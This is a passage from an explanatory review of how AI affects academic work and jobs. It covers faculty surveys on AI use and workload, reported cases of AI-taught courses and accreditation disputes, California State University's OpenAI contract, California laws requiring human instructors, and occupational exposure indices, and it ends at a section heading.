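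## Surveys of academics: what they use AI for and what it does to their workload

Trials and review records cover particular courses and conferences. Surveys reach thousands of academics in ordinary jobs, but the share of respondents who use AI ranges from 25% to 94%, depending on who ran the survey and whom they asked. Reports of these surveys also tend to conflate how many academics use AI, what they use it for, and whether it reduces their working hours. The surveys provide the weakest evidence on working hours, which matter most for jobs.

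### Who answered

The American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) and Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 1,057 US faculty in October and November 2025. In *The AI Challenge*, Watson and Rainie warn that the sample is non-scientific, because it consists of people AAC&U already knew, and that the results do not generalise. About 88% of respondents most often teach classes of 40 students or fewer, and only 2% most often teach classes of more than 100, so the survey hardly covers the large courses in which TAs do most of the marking.

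Between June and August 2025, 3,482 US faculty answered a survey by the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The survey had at least 166 respondents in each of 13 groups of disciplines, at colleges ranging from open-admission to highly selective, which makes it the best of these surveys for comparing different kinds of academics.

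EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* has 1,960 respondents, but only 12%, or about 235, are faculty. Most respondents are managers, executives or professional staff. EDUCAUSE is an association for university technology staff, and it sent out the survey with similar associations for institutional researchers, business officers and personnel staff.

For *Time for Class 2026* (2026), Tyton Partners surveyed more than 3,000 students, instructors and administrators in April and May 2026. More than 1,500 were instructors, according to D2L's *New Research Reveals AI Use Has Reached a Tipping Point* (2026). Tyton is a consultancy and investment bank for the education industry. Its partner D2L sells teaching software with AI features.

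For the AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (July 2025), a committee invited 5,000 randomly selected members to take a survey in December 2024, and about 500 responded. Selecting members at random was sound, but the low response rate may have biased the results, and AAUP members may differ from other academics. The largest survey, the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), covered 18,114 faculty in 35 countries. The council, a membership organisation for universities, does not explain how it chose the respondents.

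None of these surveys can give a reliable percentage for all academics, because people choose whether to answer and those with strong feelings about AI probably answer more often. A larger sample does not correct this bias. *Results from the 2026 Faculty in the South Survey* (Boedy, 2026) reports 2,763 responses to an AAUP survey emailed to more than 85,000 addresses, a response rate of about 3%. Almost 59% of respondents had tenure, although most US faculty are contingent.

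### How many academics use AI

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Share who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAUP | December 2024 | About 500 members | 25%, for service, administration or teaching |
| Angehr and colleagues | June–August 2025 | 3,482 US faculty | 77%, at least once in their faculty role |
| EDUCAUSE | September–October 2025 | 1,960 staff, 12% of them faculty | 94%, for work in the past six months |
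| Watson and Rainie | October–November 2025 | 1,057 US faculty | 74%, for any purpose |
| Tyton Partners | April–May 2026 | Over 1,500 US instructors | 52% at least weekly, 25% daily |
| Digital Education Council | 2026 | 18,114 faculty in 35 countries | 77% in teaching; 54% in the US and Canada |

EDUCAUSE's 94% and the AAUP's 25% can both be right. EDUCAUSE asked mainly administrators, and it counted programs such as Acrobat that have some AI features. The AAUP asked its members almost a year earlier about a narrower set of tasks. Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) asked about use for "any purpose – personal or professional", so its 74% includes people who use AI only outside work.

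Repeated surveys by the same organisation are a better guide to growth. Tyton's 2025 survey found that 30% of instructors used generative AI daily or weekly (National Law Review, 2025), and its survey a year later found that 52% used AI at least weekly. The Digital Education Council found much slower growth in the United States and Canada, where the share of faculty using AI in teaching rose from 51% to 54%. Perhaps many occasional users became weekly users while few non-users started.

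Employers do not seem to be forcing most staff to use AI. Only 11% of EDUCAUSE's respondents and 15% of the AAUP's said they had to use it at work.

### What they use it for

Preparing courses is the most common use of AI among faculty. In the College Board survey, 38% had used it to create or revise teaching materials and 24% to develop lesson plans. A third had used it to detect plagiarism or other cheating, a problem that students' use of AI has made worse. Fewer had used it for research (29%), administrative support (20%), academic writing (18%), giving students feedback (13%) or grading and assessment (12%). Nearly half of the users had tried it for only one or two purposes. Watson and Rainie listed 18 tasks, and fewer than half of their respondents used AI for even the most common one.

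EDUCAUSE's few faculty respondents seem more enthusiastic, with 63% having used AI in the past six months to create learning activities or assessments. The surveys' questions differ, but such a large gap suggests that EDUCAUSE's survey attracted people who already liked AI.

Lecturers usually prepare their own courses, so a university saves no wages when AI speeds up preparation. It could save wages if AI did the marking that TAs do, but few lecturers say they have handed marking to AI. The true share may be higher. More than 70% of Watson and Rainie's respondents considered it cheating for a teacher to grade essays with AI, so some who do it may not admit it. TAs who mark with AI may also not tell the lecturer.

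Use also varies by subject and college. Angehr and colleagues found that 56% of business and communications faculty had used AI for teaching materials, compared with 27% in English. Faculty at open-admission colleges were 9 percentage points more likely than those at the most selective colleges to use it for lesson plans and for feedback, and 9 points less likely to use it for research. These differences fit Hoxby's expectation that software would take over teaching at open-admission colleges first, but they are weak evidence for it because they are small and teachers who plan lessons with ChatGPT still teach them.

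### Lighter or heavier workloads

Tyton and the AAUP seem to disagree about what AI does to workloads. In Tyton's 2026 survey, faculty who used AI daily were nearly four times as likely as monthly users to say their workload had decreased, according to D2L's *AI Is Here. The Question Now Is What You Do With It*. The AAUP concluded in 2025 that AI adds to workloads, partly because universities require staff to attend training. The percentages it reports are about working conditions, not hours. For example, 62% of respondents said AI had made the teaching environment at least somewhat worse, and 76% said it had done the same to their enthusiasm for the job.

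The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the most favourable figure covers only daily users of AI. *New Research Data Reveals that Faculty Workload can Drop* (2025), published by D2L, which sells AI tools, reported that 36% of daily users in Tyton's 2025 survey had a lighter workload. D2L's own *Instructor Workload* repeats that figure but gives 11% for less frequent users. It also reports that, among all instructors, 38% said AI had increased their workload and 11% said AI had reduced it.

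Among instructors whose workload had grown, 71% blamed worries about cheating, 61% redesigning assessments and 47% learning to use AI tools. Redesigning assessments and learning the tools should take less time once instructors have done most of that work. But checking for cheating continues every term, and the share of faculty who call it a top challenge rose from 36% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

A lecturer can therefore save an hour by having AI draft quiz questions, then spend two hours checking essays for suspected AI use. Lecturers who don't use AI still have to do this checking. Watson and Rainie found that 73% of their respondents had dealt with academic integrity cases involving students' use of AI, although 26% did not use AI themselves.

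The answers also depend on whether the question is about AI in general or about the respondent's own use of it. When Watson and Rainie asked how AI tools had changed respondents' own work, about a third said the tools had relieved them of some routine tasks, and 28% said the time it takes to prepare and teach classes had improved. Fewer than 5% said either had got worse, and nearly half did not use AI for these things. Among those who did, about 60% said they had less routine work. The Digital Education Council found a similar share worldwide, with 63% of AI users saying it cut the time they spent on routine teaching tasks. In the United States and Canada, only 40% of users agreed and 33% disagreed.

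### How self-selection could produce both results

D2L claims that the workload benefits "only materialize past a daily use threshold" and advises universities to move faculty towards daily use. Tyton's survey cannot support this advice, because the faculty chose how often to use AI. People tend to keep using a tool that saves them time and to give up on one that does not. Suppose AI saves time for 16 lecturers out of 100, and saves the other 84 nothing however often they use it:

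| | Daily users | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves them time | 9 | 7 |
| AI saves them nothing | 16 | 68 |
| Share with a lighter workload | 36% | 9% |

Daily users are four times as likely to report a lighter workload, about the same ratio as in Tyton's survey. But none of the other 68 monthly users would save time if the university persuaded them to use AI every day.

Some jobs suit AI better than others. A business professor told the College Board about replacing research papers with projects in which students are encouraged to use AI. A psychology lecturer said he could not redesign writing assignments the way some colleagues had, because his classes have hundreds of students. The professor can easily use AI often and worry less about cheating, while the lecturer has more essays to check. D2L's *Five Findings from the 2026 Time for Class Report That Surprised Us* (2026) reports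 that faculty who build AI into assignments have lower workloads than those who ban it. Differences in subject and class size could explain part of that gap.

Self-selection can also make AI look worse than it is. Suppose AI has made the teaching environment worse for 31% of the 5,000 AAUP members who received an invitation, or 1,550 people. They are annoyed, so 20% of them answer, compared with 5.5% of everyone else:

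1,550 × 0.20 + 3,450 × 0.055 ≈ 310 + 190 = 500 answers

The survey would then show that AI had made things worse for 310 out of 500, or 62%, which is twice the true share and the same as the AAUP's figure. Nobody knows whether the real bias was close to this large. To measure how AI affects workloads, a university could give AI tools and training to a random half of its instructors for a year and have both halves log their hours, including time spent on suspected cheating.

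### AI in place of missing staff

Overwork can also lead academics to use AI. *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use, Report Finds* (Whitford, 2026) describes a December 2026 AAUP report based on a qualitative survey of more than 200 full-time and part-time faculty that April. The sample cannot show how common any experience is. Several respondents said they used AI to make up for the loss of TAs, graders and administrative support. A tenured law professor said the workload was becoming unmanageable for people who don't use AI.

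One part-time social scientist uses Claude as a "teaching assistant" on a campus that has no human TAs, so it doesn't replace one. Another respondent described something closer to substitution. Administrators hoped to cut staff and have AI make up the difference, and librarians were told to cover vacancies with AI on the understanding that the vacancies would become permanent. This is one anonymous person's account, but it shows how AI could make job cuts permanent without having caused them. If a university leaves a post empty to save money and AI makes the gap bearable, the case for filling the post gets weaker.

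This can also produce opposite answers from the same person. Suppose a TA used to spend ten hours a week marking for a course. The university cuts the post, and the lecturer now does the marking with AI in four hours. The lecturer could truthfully answer either that AI has reduced their workload, because marking without it would take ten hours, or that their workload has grown by four hours a week since the TA left. Researchers couldn't tell from either answer that the university has stopped paying for ten hours of work a week. They would have to check payroll records.

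Universities may not know either. Only 13% of EDUCAUSE's respondents said their institution measured the return on its AI spending, and most of those could not say how.

These accounts of tight budgets and heavier workloads fit labour-process theory. But academics who see AI mainly as a threat to their working conditions may be more likely to answer an AAUP survey about it. In other surveys, most faculty seem fairly calm about their own future. The Digital Education Council found that 53% did not see AI as a threat to their jobs, and 85% of the respondents in Boedy's survey expected their discipline to survive. Neither finding rules out the loss of teaching assistant jobs.

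### What reviewers say

Frontiers, a publisher of open-access journals, surveyed about 1,600 researchers in 2025, and just over half of the reviewers among them had used AI in peer review. Detectors suggest that AI played some part in roughly half of the reviews for ICLR 2026. The two figures measure different things, because the Frontiers survey counts a reviewer who tried AI once the same as one who uses it for every review. By contrast, most of Watson and Rainie's respondents, who came from all disciplines, did not use AI for scholarly work such as writing peer reviews, and many avoided AI altogether.

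Reviewers who use AI privately may still not want a conference to use it officially. In a survey of ICLR 2025 reviewers, 56% opposed official AI reviews. A year later, just over half of respondents to a survey at AAAI-26 found the conference's AI reviews useful. The two results are hard to compare directly because the AAAI respondents also included authors, and because someone can find an AI review useful and still oppose making it part of the official process. Reviewers may also have warmed to AI reviews after seeing some.

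Some AAUP members said they had used AI to review manuscripts and grant applications, and to write emails, internal reports and letters of recommendation. They described this as a way to cope with work that universities undervalue. A professor who has AI write a letter of recommendation to save time may think less about what it says.

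## Reported cases: courses taught with AI, and the contracts and laws that followed

Press reports, accreditors' letters and labour disputes describe particular courses and the people who taught them. Unlike surveys, they can sometimes show whether a university has stopped paying someone because software does the work. The cases below come from a few American and British institutions, and some led to new rules.

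### Notes, feedback and slides

In February 2025 Ella Stapleton, a final-year student at Northeastern University in Boston, found that the notes for a business course contained an instruction to ChatGPT to "expand on all areas". The slides had garbled text and photographs of office workers with extra body parts. Her syllabus prohibited students from using AI without permission. Hill (2025), in *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it*, reports that Stapleton filed a complaint, which also covered other aspects of the teaching, and asked for her tuition for the course back, more than $8,000. The university refused the refund the day after her graduation ceremony.

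AI did not replace anyone in this case. Rick Arrowood, who taught the course, is an adjunct (a contingent lecturer) with nearly two decades of experience. He had run his own class files through ChatGPT and two other programs to freshen them up, then posted the results online without checking them closely. He told Hill that he didn't use them in class, where he prefers discussion. Most of the professors Hill asked saw nothing wrong with using AI this way. One said it was like using a publisher's lesson plans, and was fine as long as the professor edited the results. Arrowood had not done that. Northeastern requires staff who use AI to check its output for "accuracy and appropriateness", according to The Huntington News, the university's student newspaper.

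An expensive university probably has little to gain financially from replacing an adjunct with software. American colleges pay part-time teachers an average of about $4,100 per course, roughly half what Stapleton alone paid. If software had taught the course for free and one student had left because of it, the university would have lost more than it saved. The calculation is different at a college with low tuition and large classes.

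Hill's second case involved marking. Marie, a student at Southern New Hampshire University, got an A for an essay in an online anthropology course. Her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT next to the grade, which included a request for some "really nice feedback". The professor said she had read the essay and used ChatGPT only as a guide, which the university allows. Marie doubted this, and when a second professor seemed to do the same thing, she transferred to another university.

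If Marie was right, AI took over one task, marking, and the teacher kept the job, the pay and the time saved. Marie said that many of her instructors had two other jobs and might have hundreds of students. An instructor paid by the course earns more per hour by handing the marking to AI. The university shares that gain only if it later gives each instructor more students.

At the University of Staffordshire in England, students on a government-funded apprenticeship programme learned to code mainly from an LLM, according to Futurism's *Clown College*. The 41 students complained about AI-generated voice lessons and slides that an LLM seemed to have written. They noticed American spellings and odd file names. Digital Watch's *AI teaching leaves Staffordshire students frustrated* reports that the accent in the voiceovers also changed abruptly, and that students said they felt deprived of knowledge.

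Staffordshire's lessons resembled the AI-made videos that did well in the ETH Zurich trial, but the trial used short clips that staff had checked. The apprentices had a much longer course with visible mistakes. They also had less bargaining power than Stapleton, because the government was paying for the course and they had no large tuition payment to ask for back.

In all three cases, students discovered the AI because someone had been careless. If a lecturer edits AI-made slides properly, students find no stray prompts and newspapers have nothing to report. Press reports therefore overrepresent bad work, and cannot show how common it is or how often AI teaching goes well.

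Favourable reports have the opposite bias, because they often come from the people who built the system. In Western University's *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI in Education*, the creator of Sidekick, an AI tutor for a Canadian business course, writes that it asks students questions instead of giving them answers and costs almost nothing per student. Sidekick may well be a success despite this bias in the reporting.

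### Degrees built around an AI tutor

In March 2026 England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, gave the London School of Innovation (LSI) the power to award its own degrees. The process began in 2022 and included an independent committee's assessment of the school's quality and standards, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *LSI wins degree-awarding powers for AI-led teaching* (2026). LSI offers master's programmes in subjects such as machine learning and entrepreneurship and planned to admit its first students in June 2026.

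Times Higher Education's *Degree-awarding powers for new provider with AI-taught courses* (2026) describes how LSI divides the work:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Presenting the material | AI, as text or through an avatar |
| Discussing each module with the student at the end | AI |
| Feedback on practice assignments | AI |
| Overseeing course content | Module leader |
| Marking work that counts towards the degree | Academics |
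| One-to-one meetings | Module leader, when a student asks |
| Looking after students' well-being | A separate support team |

LSI was new, so it did not have to dismiss any lecturers. But a conventional master's programme of the same size would need people to give the lectures and comment on practice work. A count of redundancies would miss this kind of substitution, because the posts are never created.

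The London School of Innovation (LSI) argues that its students get more individual contact with academics than they would on a comparable part-time degree. This is possible if the school uses the hours it saves for meetings. However, students may choose whether to request these meetings, and any they don't request take up no academic time. To check the claim, the regulator would need to know how many hours academics spend with each student. LSI also plans to add live lecturers in its second year, so even a school designed around AI seems to expect some demand for them.

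San Francisco Bay University describes a similar change. In its AI model, teachers spend less time lecturing and more on mentoring and careers advice, according to Enrollify's *Higher Ed Pulse*, a promotional podcast.

Maestro University, an online university in the United States, goes further than LSI. *What is Maestro*, published by Masterschool, the company that launched the project, promises every student a personal AI tutor "instead of lectures, tests, or one-size-fits-all content". Governments, employers and charities are supposed to cover the cost so that students pay nothing. *The AI College* (2026), published by the Washington think tank New America, describes Maestro as a for-profit school that replaced instructors with a chatbot. It reports widespread student frustration and possible violations of the law.

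In July 2026 the Distance Education Accrediting Commission (DEAC) ordered Maestro University to show why it should keep its accreditation. The order is mainly about ownership and honesty. Maestro Education Group had bought Bottega University in December 2025 and renamed it. The group also owns a fifth of Maestro College, whose own accreditor decided on 14 July to revoke its accreditation, subject to appeal. DEAC found misleading statements about how the two institutions were connected. The group apologised and removed the statements from its public website, but did not correct them.

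DEAC asked for evidence that Maestro's tutoring "can outperform traditional universities", as the university's website claimed, but did not object to the use of AI tutors. The Harvard and GRE trials could not be used as that evidence, because they tested only an hour or two of teaching and Maestro offers whole degrees. The university had until 1 December 2026 to respond, and DEAC will review the case in January 2027. Maestro University stays accredited until DEAC decides otherwise, but it has to arrange for another institution to teach its students if necessary.

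Accreditors can therefore restrain a university that has no teachers, even where there is no law on AI. Students take degrees partly because employers value them, and few employers would value a degree from a university that had lost its accreditation.

### California State University's contract with OpenAI

California State University (CSU) has 22 campuses and about 470,000 students. In February 2025 it agreed to pay OpenAI $16.9 million to give all students and staff 18 months of access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions. In May 2026 it extended the contract for three years at $13 million a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature.

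OpenAI did not have to compete with other bidders. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) quotes a planning document in which CSU leaders called the partnership "a huge branding" opportunity. CSU told NPR that OpenAI had offered the most cost-effective option. The university was cutting its budget at the time, by 5% at the campuses and 8% at the Chancellor's Office (Cal State LA, 2025). More than 1,600 students, staff and alumni signed a petition against renewing the contract (Mills Rodrigo, *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*, 2026).

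CSU says that AI will supplement teaching and will not teach classes. The contract therefore doesn't replace lecturers directly, but it does compete with them for money. At the national average for part-time teachers, $13 million would pay for

$13,000,000 ÷ $4,093 ≈ 3,200 courses a year

With 30 students in each, that is about 95,000 places, enough for one in five students to take an extra course. CSU's lecturers probably cost more than average, especially with benefits, so the real number would be lower.

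The contract looks cheap by comparison, at about $28 per student per year. Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at CSU's Chico campus, told NPR that without it only richer students could afford the better versions of ChatGPT. But few students seem to use CSU's version. In a CSU survey from autumn 2025, about 84% of students said they used ChatGPT, and only about a quarter of those used the version CSU provides. If that holds for all students, the renewed contract would cost about $130 for each student who uses it, not counting staff.

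More than 94,000 students and staff answered the survey. About 56% of faculty said AI had affected their work positively, but in a separate question 52% reported a negative effect, so at least 8% reported both. About 78% of faculty worried about AI's effect on job security. CSU cites the survey as evidence of strong support for AI, although the survey had no question about whether people agreed with the contract. Critics writing for the AAUP fear that the contract will reduce the value of CSU degrees.

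CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, found few attempts to replace California State University teachers with AI. The best documented dispute was at the Sacramento State campus. Alexander Sidorkin, then its chief AI officer, offered professors a custom AI tutor if they sent him their course materials. About 18 did so on the first day. University leaders then told him to withdraw the offer. The faculty union also accused him of creating a mental health chatbot for students. Sidorkin denies this and says he only recommended ChatGPT for times when no counsellor was available.

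The union took the matter to the state labour board, and the two sides settled in March 2026. Sacramento State agreed to meet and confer with the union before introducing bots "with the primary purpose of performing bargaining unit work or evaluating faculty". (Bargaining unit work is the work of the employees the union represents.) By then the university had abolished Sidorkin's post as AI officer in a round of layoffs, though he is still a professor there.

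The settlement gives the union a right to negotiate but not a veto. The university can also argue that a tutoring bot's primary purpose is to help students study after class, not to do a teacher's work. Professors may still build their own bots, and Sidorkin says that dozens at Sacramento State have done so. The clause also doesn't settle who owns the syllabi and notes that a bot would draw on, which was Noble's main worry about online courses in the 1990s. The union and CSU were still arguing about AI in their contract negotiations in mid-2026.

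### Laws that require a human teacher

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first law on the subject, AB 2370, in July 2024. The law made a single change of wording, which requires the instructor of record for a community college course (the person officially responsible for it) to be a person with the minimum qualifications to teach. According to the Office of Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes Bill to Protect Community College Faculty from Encroachment by Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law would ensure that qualified humans teach students "rather than artificial intelligence".

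The law is narrower than an earlier version of the bill, which would have banned colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching students and interacting with them regularly. That version would have allowed AI only as a "peripheral tool" for tasks such as course development, assessment and tutoring, according to CalMatters' record of the bill. Legislators dropped both provisions. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* reports that the law has no rules about using AI to grade or tutor.

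Cervantes then extended the requirement twice. SB 241 (2025) covers other community college jobs, such as librarians and counsellors. SB 928 (2026) covers CSU and became law on 27 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 928* (2026).

| Rule | What it requires | What the institution may still do |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2370, community colleges | A qualified person as instructor of record | Use AI to explain, tutor and mark under that person's name |
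| SB 241, community colleges | A qualified person in other posts, including librarians and counsellors | Leave those posts empty |
| SB 928, CSU | A qualified person as instructor of record and in every faculty post | Let staff use AI in their work and in services to students; enlarge classes |
| Sacramento State settlement | Talks with the union before using bots mainly for faculty work or to evaluate faculty | Use bots that have another main purpose |

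The faculty union, which sponsored SB 928, said the bill would help "protect faculty jobs", according to the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*. The bill protects the job title more than the number of jobs. Patrick Oberle, a geographer at Sacramento State, told CalMatters he fears a campus could encourage professors to hand their marking to AI, then enlarge classes and hire fewer people as others retire. He said this had not happened formally.

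For example, a department with 2,400 course places to fill each term might have classes of 30 and lecturers who each teach four:

2,400 ÷ 30 = 80 classes, or 20 lecturers

If AI does the marking and classes grow to 40, the department needs fewer people:

2,400 ÷ 40 = 60 classes, or 15 lecturers

A quarter of the posts would be gone, but every class would still have a qualified human instructor of record. A limit on class size or on students per lecturer would prevent this, but it would also stop the university from saving money. Because SB 928 has no such limit, it was easy to support. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, no organisation had registered opposition by the June hearing, and CSU took no position.

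The London School of Innovation could probably operate under the same kind of law, because it could name its human module leaders as instructors of record and leave most of the teaching to AI. The laws would be a bigger obstacle to a college with no qualified teachers.

In September 2026 Newsom also signed laws restricting the use of AI to dismiss, overrule or monitor workers in general, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The laws seem aimed at software that makes decisions about employees, so they may not help a part-time lecturer whose contract a dean lets expire because AI now does some of the work.

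### Whether teaching can be split into functions

LSI's founders assume a university can give some parts of teaching to AI and keep the rest for people. The school's president, identified as Mr Khamooshi in Future Campus' *Masters students to be taught with AI in UK* (2026), writes that AI is "unbundling" an academic's old roles as teacher, examiner and authority. He thinks AI will take over explanation and practice feedback, leaving academics with "intellectual arbitration", a more demanding job.

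Colin Beer, who writes a blog on education, argued in October 2026 that this misunderstands teaching. He thinks a good teacher judges what a particular student needs at a particular moment and notices when that need changes. Teachers also help students become intellectually independent, and build the relationships through which students come to understand a discipline and see themselves as part of it. Beer accepts that AI can help with all of this, but he thinks a university that automates explanation and feedback has not replaced the teacher's role.

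The Canadian online-learning specialist Stephen Downes disagrees with Beer. In a reply with the same title as Beer's post, *The Real Threat Isn’t AI Replacing Teachers. It’s Universities Thinking It Can*, Downes (2026) says that Beer overstates what teachers do, since students build their own relationships and a teacher can at most assist. He also thinks AI will very likely be able to provide judgement, recognition and support. He expects people to eventually skip teaching and get the knowledge they need while doing whatever they want to do.

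Downes has a point about what many students receive. Most freshmen in Hoxby's data on open-admission colleges never met faculty informally. Beer describes a skilled teacher with time for each student, but a lecturer with hundreds of students cannot give most of them that time. For those students, the realistic alternative to AI is often a recorded lecture and a brief comment on an essay.

Cai's AI supervisors at Leiden, which failed to check whether she had time for her plans, lacked the kind of judgement Beer describes. Researchers could test whether newer models would notice unprompted that a student is disengaging. They could give some first-year students a human personal tutor and others an AI with the same records and the same instructions to check on them, then compare how many drop out and how well the rest work without help a year later. If the results were equal, Beer would need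 to explain what else a teacher contributes.

Downes's prediction that teaching will disappear leaves out grades and degrees. A shopkeeper who learns accounting from AI may not need a certificate, but would need one to get a job as an accountant. LSI uses AI for most of its teaching, but academics still mark the work that counts towards grades.

In another post, Downes discusses Hollis Robbins's warning that universities cannot keep charging high fees for teaching that is worse than "a $20/month AI subscription". Robbins wants universities to rely on the best quarter of their teachers, who offer mentorship and detailed criticism. That would replace far more people than anything CSU has proposed. Downes objects that universities don't have the data to identify the best quarter. Student evaluations would be a poor substitute, because the AI-tutor trials found that satisfaction can rise or fall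 without exam scores doing the same.

*Bullshit Universities*, a philosophical paper, rejects the compromise that Beer and California's legislators accept. It argues that teachers are role models and that education is social, which is close to Beer's view. But it argues that the history of automation makes it naive to expect AI to assist teachers without replacing them, and it recommends smaller classes instead. Oberle's fear about marking is an example of how assistance could turn into replacement. In the 19-university trial, AI assisted instructors without replacing any, but nobody was trying to cut costs, so the trial is weak evidence about what a university short of money would do.

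In *An AI University would be great*, the economist Joshua Gans separates whether AI could do all of a university's work from whether universities would then replace people with it. He thinks history gives little reason to expect them to adapt. LSI's director of education likewise told Times Higher Education that change is easier for a new institution than for a large one. If they are right, AI may threaten academic jobs less through dismissals at established universities than through new competitors that never hire many lecturers. Those competitors would first have to attract students who could get a degree from a better-known university.

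## Exposure estimates and employment figures: academic jobs and the junior posts that lead to them

The cases above involve a few institutions, so they cannot show how many academic jobs AI has affected across a country. National figures are either exposure indices, which rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do or speed up, or counts of university staff. Neither directly measures AI replacing staff, because an index does not show what employers will do and a staff count can fall for many reasons.

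### How researchers build an exposure index

Most indices start from O*NET, the US database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Researchers rate how far AI could help with each task, then combine the ratings into one score per occupation. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, describe the newest index, from November 2026. They had seven LLMs rate 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task. Each LLM judged whether a worker with an up-to-date AI agent could finish the task in half the time or less, at the same quality, and chose one of four labels:

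| Label | Meaning | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time | 0 |
| E1 | A general-purpose AI agent can halve it | 1 |
| E2 | AI can halve it only with extra software or access to internal data | 0.5 |
| E3 | AI can halve it only if it also interprets images or video | 0.5 |

The score for the whole occupation is an average weighted by time:

occupation score = sum of (share of working time × task score)

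The time shares and labels below for a sociology lecturer are illustrative, but they follow the instructions Mouchel and colleagues gave the LLMs. Under those instructions, drafting materials for a talk can be E1, while giving the talk in person is E0.

| Task | Share of time | Label | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing syllabi, slides and assignments | 20% | E1 | 0.20 |
| Lecturing and leading discussions | 25% | E0 | 0 |
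| Marking essays and exams | 20% | E2 | 0.10 |
| Seeing students in office hours | 10% | E0 | 0 |
| Reading and writing for research | 20% | E1 | 0.20 |
| Committee meetings | 5% | E0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.50 |

Preparation and research take up 40% of this lecturer's week, so halving that time would free 20% of the week, or one day in five. If someone also built the software for marking, the time freed would rise to 30%. A score of 0.50 therefore does not mean that AI could do half of the job.

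Raters can reasonably disagree about marking. Those who think an AI agent could open the essays in a browser and mark them would choose E1, which raises the lecturer's score to 0.60. Those who doubt that the marks would be as good would choose E0, which lowers it to 0.40.

Mouchel and colleagues give half weight to speed-ups that need further software (E2) or image capabilities (E3), a convention they took from a 2023 index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which used ratings by GPT-4. To see how much the weight matters, they counted the Americans in occupations that score above 0.5. With the 2023 ratings, the count is 5.5 million if these speed-ups get no weight and 74.1 million if they get full weight. In the version of the new index that they adjusted to actual use of Claude, it ranges from 8.6 million to 45.0 million. The choice of weight depends on how much credit an index should give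 to software that nobody has built yet, so better evidence about AI would not settle it.

### Where university teachers rank

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) ranked occupations by their exposure to language modelling, and the results alarmed many academics. Felten and colleagues rated abilities instead of tasks, using a survey in which respondents had judged how closely ten uses of AI were related to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. They kept only the answers about language modelling and weighted each ability by its importance and prevalence in each occupation.

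University teachers of different subjects filled 14 of the top 20 places. Telemarketers came first, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. In an earlier version, which gave all ten uses of AI equal weight, history was the only university subject whose teachers made the top 20. Yet scores in the two versions were very closely correlated (0.979), so small differences in score must have moved many occupations in or out of the list.

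Felten and colleagues wrote that exposure could lead to either substitution or augmentation, but newspapers did not always make this distinction. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes a 2023 article headlined "ChatGPT could replace telemarketers, teachers and traders".

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. An occupation scores highly if people often use Copilot for the activities it involves, and if Copilot usually completes them and can handle at least a moderate part of the work. University teachers scored 0.31, joint sixth among more than 90 occupational groups. Media and communication workers scored highest, at 0.38, and schoolteachers scored 0.18.

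A conversation can raise the score for university teachers even if no teacher took part. Explaining things is much of what a chatbot does, so if a plumber asks Copilot how a pension works, the conversation probably counts as evidence that AI can teach. The data also come from 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index gives 20 of 22 broad occupational groups, including education, lower scores than the 2023 ratings did. The exceptions are law and business. Scores fell mainly because the seven LLMs labelled only 12–24% of tasks as E2 or E3, compared with 41% in 2023.

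Some university teachers still rank near the top of recent exposure indices. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which calculates exposure from job advertisements, puts library science teachers among the ten most exposed occupations, with a score of 0.718, though the United States has only 4,500 of them. The International Labour Organization's 2025 scores put university teachers as a whole at the 69th percentile of 427 occupations, according to *University and Higher Education Teachers*, a Singulariki web page that republishes the data. The indices rank university teaching as more exposed than most work, but they differ on whether it is near the very top.

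### What educators delegate to Claude

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked at how educators themselves use it. Its researchers selected about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025, all from accounts with university email addresses and about tasks typical of educators, such as writing a syllabus. About 57% concerned developing curricula, 13% research and 7% assessing students. They then separated conversations in which the user handed a task over to Claude from those in which the two worked on it together:

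| Task | Delegated to Claude | Shared with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Managing finances and fundraising | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Keeping student records and evaluating performance | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Managing admissions and enrolment | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| Supervising students' academic work | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Advising students | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Writing grant proposals | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Teaching, including preparing materials | 22.6% | 77.4% |

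Educators delegated administration most and teaching least. They delegated the work in 48.9% of conversations about marking, but only 7% of all conversations were about marking, so delegated marking made up about 3% of the total, or roughly 2,500 conversations. Anthropic also surveyed 22 early adopters at Northeastern University, who thought marking was the task AI did worst. Some educators may delegate marking anyway because they dislike it or have too much of it.

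These records cannot show whether lecturers used the marks, or whether a paid TA would otherwise have done the marking. Anthropic did not know users' job titles, so some of the "educators" may have been TAs doing their paid marking faster. The filter kept only about 1.5% of conversations from university addresses, because it left out questions that a student might also have asked.

### Why a high score does not predict job losses

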